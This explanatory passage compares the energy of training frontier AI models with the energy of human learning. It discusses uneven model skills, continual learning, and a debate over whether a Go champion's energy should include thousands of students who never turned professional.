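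The strongest models of late 2026 make the mismatch larger. They are better than most people at mathematics, programming and many other tasks, but worse than people at some tasks that children find easy. If we set the level by the models' best subjects, AI passed most people while its training still used far more energy than a person's learning. If we require a model to match an adult at everything, there may not yet be a training run to use as the formula's starting point.

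People also keep learning past the age chosen for the comparison. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* points out that the brain has no separate stages for learning and for using what it has learned. A trained language model usually keeps the same parameters while in use. For a job that requires constant learning, a fair comparison would have to include the energy of retraining the model, so the two energies would meet later than if only one training run were counted.

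The human energy figure may be much too low for exceptional skill. A commenter on *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* argues that producing a champion at the board game Go takes more than training one brain. Tens of thousands of children attend full-time Go schools, and almost all of them fail to become professionals. A program such as MuZero reaches champion level in one training run, and its developers can keep the result indefinitely.

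Counting the learning of 10,000 people toward the champion's total would raise the human figure to 35,000 MWh, nearly as much energy as training Llama 3.1 405B used. At the central rate, the energy needed to match the illustrative 2026 run would then fall to the human figure in mid-2027 instead of early 2034. Another commenter objects that Go professionals also cook, file taxes and see in three dimensions, so their brains use energy for much more than Go. The first commenter replies that nobody who wants a Go champion is paying for those other skills.

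Both arguments are reasonable, but they suit different comparisons. Counting thousands of learners makes sense for a skill that most students never acquire. Counting one lifetime makes more sense for abilities that nearly everyone develops, such as conversation, because few people fail to learn them. A frontier language model has some abilities of each kind, so the same training run can use far more energy than human learning for one task and about as much for another.
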